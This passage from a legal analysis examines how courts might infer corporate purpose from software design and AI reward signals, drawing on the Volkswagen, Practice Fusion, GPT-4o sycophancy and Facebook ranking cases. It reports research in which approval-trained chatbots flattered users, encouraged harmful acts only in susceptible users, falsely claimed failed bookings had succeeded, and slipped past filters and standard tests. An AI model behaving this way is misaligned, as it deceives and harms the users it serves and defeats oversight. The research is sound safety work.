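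The Seventh Circuit judges wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but a rational jury "easily could have found" intent from all of it together. An appeals court reviewing a conviction reads the evidence in the prosecution's favor, so the ruling allows jurors to infer purpose from a program's design but doesn't require them to.

Coscia, who had been sentenced to three years in prison, later asked for a new trial, citing data errors in an exhibit and the indictments of other traders for similar conduct. The court denied the motion, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Coscia* (2021). In any event, an error in a chart of trades would not change what Park had said about Coscia's request for the program.

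### Volkswagen's test detector

In 2006 Volkswagen supervisors realized that the company could not design a diesel engine that met strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. According to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017, engineers instead wrote software to recognize the government's emissions test. Regulators ran the test on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. When the software detected that schedule, the emission controls worked fully. On the road the software cut them back, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. The company admitted that about 585,000 cars sold in the United States had such software.

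US rules let a carmaker reduce emission controls in some conditions, such as when an overheating engine could be damaged, if it discloses and justifies the reductions. Volkswagen's software reduced the controls based on whether a test was under way, which makes no difference to what an engine needs. A carmaker can have honest reasons to detect test rollers, since stability control may misread a car whose front wheels spin while its back wheels stand still. But that does not explain why the car should emit more nitrogen oxides everywhere else. The rule could not have got into the software by accident, because someone had to put the test schedule into the code. It helped Volkswagen only as long as regulators did not know about it, and the supervisors knew that the cars could not have been sold if the company had disclosed it.

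Emails and meetings, rather than the code itself, showed who had approved it. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that a similar Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning cheating on the test, and that they could not use it in that form. That November, after engineers objected, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts were failing in Volkswagen customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the cars start in road mode and added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. A senior supervisor approved the change in 2013, and employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars. After that, the company could hardly have claimed that the test detector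 was old code nobody had noticed.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said prosecutors had seen "a level of knowledge and intent" that set Volkswagen apart from other carmakers, according to The Washington Times (2017). IAV, an engineering company that helped design and test Volkswagen's software, agreed to pay $35 million, the Department of Justice reported. Because Volkswagen pleaded guilty, no jury decided what the code proved about the company's intent.

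Some employees destroyed documents when they learned that the company was about to order staff to preserve them. They could not remove the software from cars already sold, and researchers at West Virginia University had by then measured how differently the cars performed on the road.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

The Practice Fusion case is harder, because its software looked harmless. The company gave doctors free medical records software and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts in it. From July 2016 until the spring of 2019, one set of alerts prompted doctors to record a patient's pain score, take a fuller pain history and choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The options included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, specialist referral and opioids. Doctors could not tell from the menu that Purdue Pharma had paid nearly $1 million for the alerts.

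The records of how the companies designed the alerts revealed their purpose. Practice Fusion admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that one of its employees had estimated the program would gain the opioid maker 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid revenue. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal: "We'll walk the client through the ROI." Purdue's marketing staff then asked for "Extended Release Opioids", the long-acting and more dangerous kind that Purdue sold, to appear as a treatment option, and the change was made.

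Both companies had a medical reason not to do this. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed opioids for chronic pain at all. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alerts and did not follow them. They had also discussed using the software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but did not pursue an alert for that. Prosecutors had a record of the safer design and of what the companies built instead, whereas the government in the federal tobacco case had failed to prove that the tobacco companies rejected safer designs.

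The contract stated that the alerts would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But in May 2016 a Practice Fusion employee noted that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective. This is better evidence of purpose than the contract, because the employee was telling colleagues what the client wanted, while the contract's wording would protect both companies if an outsider read it.

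In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to long-acting opioids and that patients on the long-acting drugs were the least likely to have lower pain scores. The alerts ran for more than two years after that and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received them prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. That comparison alone does not prove the alerts caused the difference, since the two groups may have had different patients. But prosecutors did not have to prove causation, because the crime was taking money in return for recommending the drugs.

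Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million and a civil settlement of about $118.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted the opioid kickback under a deferred prosecution agreement. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alert programs, but the claims about those remain allegations. Practice Fusion's owner, Allscripts, said the conduct took place before it bought the company, Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

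Purdue's chairman, Robert Miller, admitted in court only that "one purpose" of the prompt was to increase opioid sales, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. That admission was enough because federal courts have long held that a payment can be an illegal kickback if one of its purposes is to win orders, even if it also pays for something useful.

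The case also depended on records that Steven Mack, a former sales executive, tried to destroy. He admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. The agreement required the company to put its documents online, and more than 400 are now public.

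### What made the inference strong

Three kinds of evidence showed purpose in the Coscia and Volkswagen cases. The clearest was an explicit instruction. Coscia asked Park for a decoy, and Volkswagen's supervisors told engineers to go ahead with software they knew was for cheating. The software also had a function with no plausible lawful use, such as canceling an order because it had begun to fill. Finally, evidence linked the person who asked for the software to its results. Coscia commissioned the programs, traded with them and kept the profits.

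One of these signs was missing in Practice Fusion. A pain alert can help patients, so prosecutors could not prove intent from its function and needed the forecast, the payment and the marketers' edits. This case is the closest of the three to a dispute over a chatbot or a video feed.

In all three cases, what the software did was also close to what the law prohibited. The law against spoofing covers orders a trader intends to cancel, and Coscia's software canceled them. Once prosecutors had proved he wanted the software to work that way, they had little left to prove about his state of mind. Wanting more minutes of use, by contrast, is lawful in itself.

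### When nobody writes the behavior

If Volkswagen had trained an engine controller instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers might have rewarded it for low emissions on the government's test schedule and for power and fuel economy in all driving. Using the test schedule to measure emissions would be a natural shortcut. The controller could then have learned to pollute less during tests than on the road, because that earned the highest reward. Regulators would have measured the same gap but found no test schedule in the code and no email proposing to cheat.

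Explicit instructions are still evidence when a system is trained, but they prove less. A company has to choose a reward, and the engineer who set it up can testify, as Park did, about what managers asked for. But if they asked for more minutes of use, she can testify only to that, and she may not know why the system began making users feel guilty about leaving. Coscia's answer that "that's just how it was programmed" was weak because Park had written the rules at his request. A chatbot company that says "that's just how it was trained" may be telling the truth, because its managers may never have asked for the behavior.

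A function with no lawful use is usually much harder to find. A reward for minutes of use has an innocent explanation, which the steering-wheel check lacked, because use also rises when a chatbot is helpful or entertaining. A narrower reward might not have one. If the companion chatbot firm gave extra reward only for messages that users sent after saying goodbye, it would struggle to explain that as a measure of usefulness. Developers also write some of a trained model's instructions by hand, and a plaintiff can treat a written instruction to discourage users from logging off much as prosecutors treated Volkswagen's code.

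The link that survives best is the one between the person who asked and the result, in the form it took at Practice Fusion. The company didn't control what doctors prescribed, but it forecast the effect of its alerts, took money based on that forecast, measured the shift toward long-acting opioids and kept the alerts running. Managers at the chatbot firm might likewise approve a reward signal because they expect it to add minutes among the heaviest users, check that it did and keep it. That would connect them to the extra minutes even though no one wrote the behavior that produced them. To connect them to the student's lost sleep, her lawyers would need evidence that the managers had learned about that too.

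## What a training objective or reward signal shows about purpose

A reward for minutes of use is stronger or weaker evidence of purpose depending on what else the developers rewarded, how heavily they weighted each signal, and who changed those weightings and why.

### How a reward changes a model

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then usually adjust it with rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each reply gets a score on every reward signal, often from another program that predicts how a human rater or user would react. The training software multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring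 replies become slightly more likely and low-scoring ones slightly less. Developers repeat this for many prompts.

With three signals, the total reward for one reply is

R = (w₁ × preference) + (w₂ × thumbs-up) + (w₃ × safety)

where the w's are the weights. Suppose the student tells her companion chatbot that she is thinking of dropping out of college. One sampled reply is candid: it mentions the classes she has missed and suggests seeing an adviser. The other is flattering and calls her brave. All the numbers here are invented.

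| Reply | Preference | Thumbs-up | Safety | Total with weights 0.6 / 0 / 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Under the old weights, the candid reply's total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84. A common training method compares each reply's total with the average for the sampled replies. That average is 0.74 under the old weights, so training makes the candid reply more likely. Under the new weights the average is 0.695, and training makes the flattering reply more likely instead, although the replies and their individual scores are the same.

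The new weights prove that somebody decided users' clicks should count for half of the total, but not that anybody decided flattery should win. If the firm keeps preference and safety in their old ratio of three to two, the flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once the thumbs-up weight passes about 0.29. An engineer who chose 0.25 out of the same wish to please users would have trained a candid chatbot. So the student's lawyers should ask whether anyone compared the totals for flattering and candid replies before training. A manager who saw that comparison and still approved 0.5 knew he was promoting flattering replies.

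Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which reply wins, so it would be true but misleading for them to tell the jury that the firm cut the weight on safety in half, from 0.4 to 0.2. The engineer could have left the old weights at 0.6 and 0.4 and added thumbs-up at a weight of 1. Every total would double, the flattering reply would win by the same proportion, and the log would show no cut to the safety weight. For the same reason, a firm that did this couldn't defend itself by pointing out that it never changed the safety weight.

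### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this kind of problem with ChatGPT when an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users, made it strikingly sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to change the chatbot's written instructions, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

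OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, without enough thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and approves its models. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The mechanism is the same as in the invented example, but OpenAI did not publish the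 reward weights and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model's behavior generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to judge how it felt, said it seemed slightly off. OpenAI's approval process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI chose the favorable test results over the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

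On this account, OpenAI acted with the purpose of winning users' approval and had, at most, a vague warning about the model's behavior. Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk, and a tester's feeling that something is off doesn't meet that standard. The account does support a finding of negligence, since a jury could decide that a careful company that had already discussed sycophancy would have tested for it.

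*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, later described a more specific warning. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

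That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Both could be true if the discussion happened outside formal testing. In a lawsuit, the dates of the messages and who had read them would matter far more than the company's or reporters' summaries.

What OpenAI did next may be better evidence than the reward signal. It went back to a March version called GG, because earlier versions lacked GG's gains in math, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and these included GG. "Annoying" falls well short of "dangerous", but in its second explanation OpenAI had itself linked such behavior to mental health and emotional over-reliance. A user harmed that June could therefore argue that the company knew about the problem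 in the model she was using. A user harmed in March, before any of this, would have only the training choices and whatever warnings came with them. (Plaintiffs suing OpenAI now cite the episode in their complaints.)

OpenAI can point out that the update violated its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who worried that OpenAI had trained a model with goals so different from those it wanted. That criticism supports the company's claim that it did not intend the result, though the Model Spec's rule also shows that the company had recognized the danger. Fortune also described a hacker's claim to have extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, which told it to "match the user's vibe". If genuine, that line is closer to Volkswagen's code than any reward is, because a person wrote it. But asking a chatbot to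 match someone's tone is ordinary and doesn't require it to flatter them.

### Targets for daily use

A company can leave engagement out of the reward and still select for it. Suppose it trains five candidate models on helpfulness alone, tests each on users and releases the one whose users most often return the next day. OpenAI chose HH in a similar way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI.

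In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it presented as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It denied measuring success by time spent or clicks, and said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback since the sycophantic update. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the Times much the same account, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

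Two months after that post, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced severe competitive pressure. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, for The Wall Street Journal, that Altman's "code red" memo in December called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that it had produced a "wow" bump in daily users.

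The 5% target is strong evidence that daily use was a purpose, since managers set it themselves in plain words. It is weaker evidence that the company trained its models for that purpose, because a company can also win daily users with advertising or a faster app. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* would supply some of the missing evidence. It summarized a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the final tuning of models and that some employees objected. Because this account is secondhand, a plaintiff would need the tuning records themselves.

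Altman's December memo came after he had seen what heavier reliance on user feedback could do. If a later model became sycophantic for the same reason, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim it had not foreseen this. In its favor, OpenAI had by then released a less validating default model, GPT-5, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, republished from the Journal, reported that officials cited the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's potential for harm as one reason for retiring it. OpenAI's public explanation was that few people still used the model, and the company said it kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to distress.

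### Facebook's points

OpenAI's weights remain private, but some of Facebook's are known. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions." He expected this to reduce the time users spent on the site. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the internal scoring system in 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

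These points prove a purpose to get people to comment and share, which the company stated at the time. They are poor evidence of a purpose to make people angry. The "angry" reaction initially counted for as much as "love", as one would expect if the designers simply wanted strong responses of any kind.

Later records are more damaging. The Washington Post's Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in 2021 that an employee had warned early on that favoring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of "angry" to zero, and its researchers found that people then saw less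 misinformation and were no less active. From 2019 until the 2020 cuts, the company was therefore using a weight it had specific reasons to distrust.

Hagey and Horwitz also reported a reason for keeping part of the formula. Staff had proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to pass along in long chains. According to an employee's notes of an April 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg was open to tests but would not launch the change broadly if it significantly reduced the interactions measure. The notes tie the decision to a named executive and a trade-off he had in mind, which no table of weights can do. Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system and that political divisions had been growing long before it adopted the formula.

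Plaintiffs can't always use a revision like Facebook's. Federal evidence rules bar them from offering a fix made after the injury as proof of fault or defect, so that companies won't delay repairs to protect themselves in court. The bar does not cover fixes made before the injury, and a plaintiff may use a later fix to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

### From an objective to a purpose

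Plaintiffs have a reasonable argument for inferring a developer's purpose from a training objective. Developers choose a reward from many possible ones, pay for the computing to train on it, check whether the number went up and often repeat the process. People who do all this to raise a quantity want it to rise. The FDA reasoned in much the same way about tobacco companies that engineered their cigarettes to keep nicotine levels up. But the argument shows only that developers wanted to raise the quantity itself.

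A company will usually answer that the reward is a proxy for something it can't measure. It can't measure whether a conversation helped a student, so it measures whether the student clicked thumbs-up. Facebook couldn't measure meaningful interaction, so it counted comments. Every developer has to use proxies, and all of them are inaccurate in some cases, so choosing an imperfect one proves little. The defense gets weaker once staff have shown that the proxy diverges from the stated goal. Keeping the measure after that is some evidence that the company wanted more time spent on its product all along, because a company that wanted satisfied users would be expected to change it.

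Companies will also say that they did not foresee the effects. This defense is stronger if the harm came from a combination of several changes, as OpenAI believes it did in April 2025. Carroll and colleagues stress that the objective alone often doesn't show what a system has an incentive to do. A model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, whatever its reward. They recommend examining the whole training setup. How far ahead the training counts rewards is especially relevant to lawyers. A recommender can't addict anyone with a single post, so if its training counts only the next click, it has little incentive to change the user. If the training adds up rewards over months, shifting her tastes or habits now can increase later rewards. The student's lawyers should therefore ask whether the chatbot firm scored single replies or months of use, and why.

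Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that after so many failed launches, chatbots' problems are "readily foreseeable". That is a good argument for negligence but too general to prove knowledge, since a company can know that chatbots misbehave without knowing what behavior its own reward signal will produce. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, went further when she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm was "foreseen". She had tested an earlier model in 2020, when staff were debating Replika, a companion app built on it. Her statement shows that at least one employee recognized the danger five years before the sycophantic update, but a plaintiff would still have to connect that awareness to the people who approved the update.

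Several people often choose a reward for different reasons. A researcher may add thumbs-up data because it flags broken answers, while a product manager wants more daily users and a safety engineer accepts the change after getting a test added. The tobacco appeal is a warning against combining their motives. Sometimes no person chose the weighting, because engineers let a program try hundreds and keep the best. The useful question is then who decided what "best" meant.

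Some researchers would attribute intent to the system itself. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition that co-author Henry Ashton modeled on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Testing this usually requires knowing the system's goals and how it represents the world, and developers often can't extract either from a language model. Even a successful test would not be evidence of what the managers intended.

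### Judging the conduct instead

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, would largely avoid the question. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intent could let companies escape liability by acting through software. They propose holding the programs, and through them the people and organizations that build and use them, to objective standards. A court might ask whether the company reduced risk as much as a reasonable one would have, or it might presume that the actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

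For injury claims, this is close to existing law on negligence and design defect. The proposal would help the student most where a statute requires intent and the chatbot did something that no employee had planned. But it would not establish how blameworthy the managers were, which a jury must consider when deciding punitive damages.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, goes further and judges the choice of reward by the duties a developer owes its users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in the interests of someone who depends on its judgment. Lange argues that a company takes on this role when it builds an assistant that invites long-term reliance and presents itself as on the user's side. Training on engagement, retention or satisfaction metrics can then put the company in a conflict of loyalty, and it can breach its duty even if no user is harmed. On this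 theory the reward record would supply nearly all the evidence, because the objective itself creates the conflict and the plaintiff need not prove what managers hoped for. The hard part is persuading a court that the relationship is fiduciary. Companies will say that they sell a product, and scholars have disputed Balkin's earlier proposal to treat online services as fiduciaries for users' information.

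### How much one fact adds

When a legal claim does depend on purpose, jurors have to decide how much weight to give each record. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds that the hypothesis is true by this ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless.

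Take the claim that managers at the companion chatbot firm wanted users who could not stop. Suppose a juror starts by thinking this 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then she learns that the reward included session length. If the managers wanted compulsive use, the chance of finding such a reward might be 90%. But plenty of firms with no such wish reward session length too, say 60% of them. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, and the juror's estimate rises only to 14%. (For the much easier claim that the managers wanted longer sessions, the same fact might have a ratio of 18.)

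The table adds three more facts, again with invented numbers.

| What the juror learns | Chance if managers wanted compulsive use | Chance if they did not | Ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward included session length | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A tester warned managers that some users could not stop, and they kept the reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 33% |
| Managers rejected a version that users liked equally but used less at night | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 67% |
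| A manager wrote that he had raised the weight to hold on to people who were trying to quit | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 95% |

The rejected version is strong evidence because it removes the best innocent explanation. If users were just as happy with the gentler chatbot, satisfaction can't be why the firm rejected it, though cost or a technical fault might be. With the evidence so far, the juror thinks purpose is more likely than not, but perhaps not by the clear and convincing margin that punitive damages require. The manager's stated reason is the strongest evidence, since hardly anyone would write it without having that purpose. On its own, it would raise the juror's estimate of the probability of purpose from 10% to 53%.

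Multiplying the ratios assumes that the facts are independent once the managers' purpose is settled, which they rarely are in a real company. If managers turned down the gentler version at the meeting where they heard the tester's warning, the two records partly duplicate each other and the true combined ratio is lower. Courts also distrust invented numbers. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied made-up probabilities for the suspects' features, such as a blond ponytail and a yellow car, to suggest that their guilt was nearly certain. A lawyer would do better to use the arithmetic to decide which records to request.

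A thorough search that finds no message from the manager should lower the juror's estimate only slightly, from 67% to 62%, because on the table's figures four in five firms that wanted compulsive use would never have written one. If the firm deleted the messages after learning of the lawsuit, she has even less reason to lower her estimate.

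## Experiments on what engagement and approval rewards produce

A company that admits choosing a reward can still argue that nobody could have predicted its effects. The strength of that argument rests partly on what researchers had already published, since claims of negligence and failure to warn depend on what could have been foreseen or known at the time. Krook's point that chatbot launches keep going wrong helps the student a little, but an experiment that ties one kind of reward to one kind of behavior helps her more.

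### Rewarding longer conversations

Developers rarely publish an engagement objective, but Chai Research did in March 2023. It runs an app on which millions of people a day chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the critical property to optimize in such a bot is its "level of engagement and entertainment".

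The researchers took their labels from what users did, because paying people to rate every reply would have been slow and expensive. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking and bad if the conversation ended. In another, it counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The researchers trained a small model on up to 24 million examples to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the small model scored highest. Chai did not retrain the chatbot on the scores, so a lawyer who asked only for the chatbot's training logs would miss the engagement objective.

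In A/B tests against the same chatbot without the scoring model, Chai's best version lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Chai also followed groups of new users for thirty days, usually with at least 10,000 people per group. One of these tests compared three scoring models.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
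| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward based on predicting whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide to which version people would return to, which makes it harder for a company to defend length as a stand-in for satisfaction. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

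*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Meta and New York University, measured how such a reward changes a chatbot's replies. It used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online, and the messages people sent back. The method resembled Chai's, but with 20 candidate replies instead of four. When the scoring model predicted whether the user would answer at all, controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% of the total, and unfriendly or confrontational ones from 9% to 12.5%. People who compared the new replies with the old ones did not prefer the new ones. When the model instead predicted whether the user would send a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%.

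Pang and colleagues suggested that the bot might be provoking people into answering one more time. They cited Chai's work and wrote that engagement metrics have negative consequences that other signals can reduce. A plaintiff can use this as evidence of both a warning and a safer alternative. The evidence is modest, though, because another language model labeled the replies as controversial or unfriendly, and a rude chatbot is very different from one that keeps a student up until four in the morning.

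Meta later built a product on an engagement objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement, roughly how regularly people use the characters and how much their users use them. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions beat the one before in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

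This is clear evidence that Meta meant to raise engagement, but weaker evidence that it meant to harm users. Meta put each version through safety tests and a red-team review before release, and the researchers tracked needless refusals, lecturing and broken character instructions as well as engagement. They list no measure of whether people wanted to use the characters less. Jason Weston, a Meta researcher, is an author of both papers, so someone at the company knew about the 2023 warning. Under the tobacco appeal ruling, a plaintiff would still have to show that the people who approved the product also knew about it.

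### Training on approval from simulated users

Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards a chatbot for users' approval instead of the time they spend with it. In November 2024, five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, reported the results of training a chatbot on approval alone.

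The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They used other language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

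| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, which a software error blocks | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
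| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly every setting except action advice. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist was considering taking medication from work and selling it to pay for scratch cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

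Most people would not reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, so the researchers made the therapy setting more realistic. They gave some users background notes that described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to tell users apart without explicit descriptions. When half the users were susceptible and the only clue was a favorite color, red for the susceptible and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned to go by color. When the opening messages were identical and it had to work out the difference by talking, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

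Selective harm of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot misbehaves with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations will find about 20 bad ones, while a firm with ten million users will have 200,000 people affected. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a product was safe. They can still support managers' claims that they believed it was safe, at least if nobody had told them how little the tests would catch.

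The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter let much of this through, although it had instructions to watch for deception. A company that added safety data and got better scores could sincerely believe it had solved the problem.

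When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. In one example it added that it needed to validate the user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". A plaintiff's lawyer would want to show jurors that line, but it would not reveal a manager's motives. The researchers had also used what they call a very extreme prompt to make the model explain its motives, and they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

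Williams and colleagues acknowledge other limits. No real person took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The booking software always failed, and in the action-advice setting users who took the risk had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. They set out to show that such behavior can emerge, not to measure how often. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

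### What studies with real people add

Later work supports the milder part of this result. When Nie and colleagues trained models to predict real users' thumbs-up, they found that people tend to click it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained on those clicks learns to favor flattery, which they linked to the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT. They judged such signals unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. That a developer with real traffic saw the danger and limited its use of the signal undercuts a competitor's claim that the effect was impossible to foresee. It also suggests that training on approval need not end as badly as it did in the simulations.

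Users' preferences help explain the pull toward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants gave these ratings on seven-point scales right after a single conversation, and the researchers did not check whether anyone came back. The study involved no reward training, so it shows what users would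 reward but not how a company's training used those preferences.

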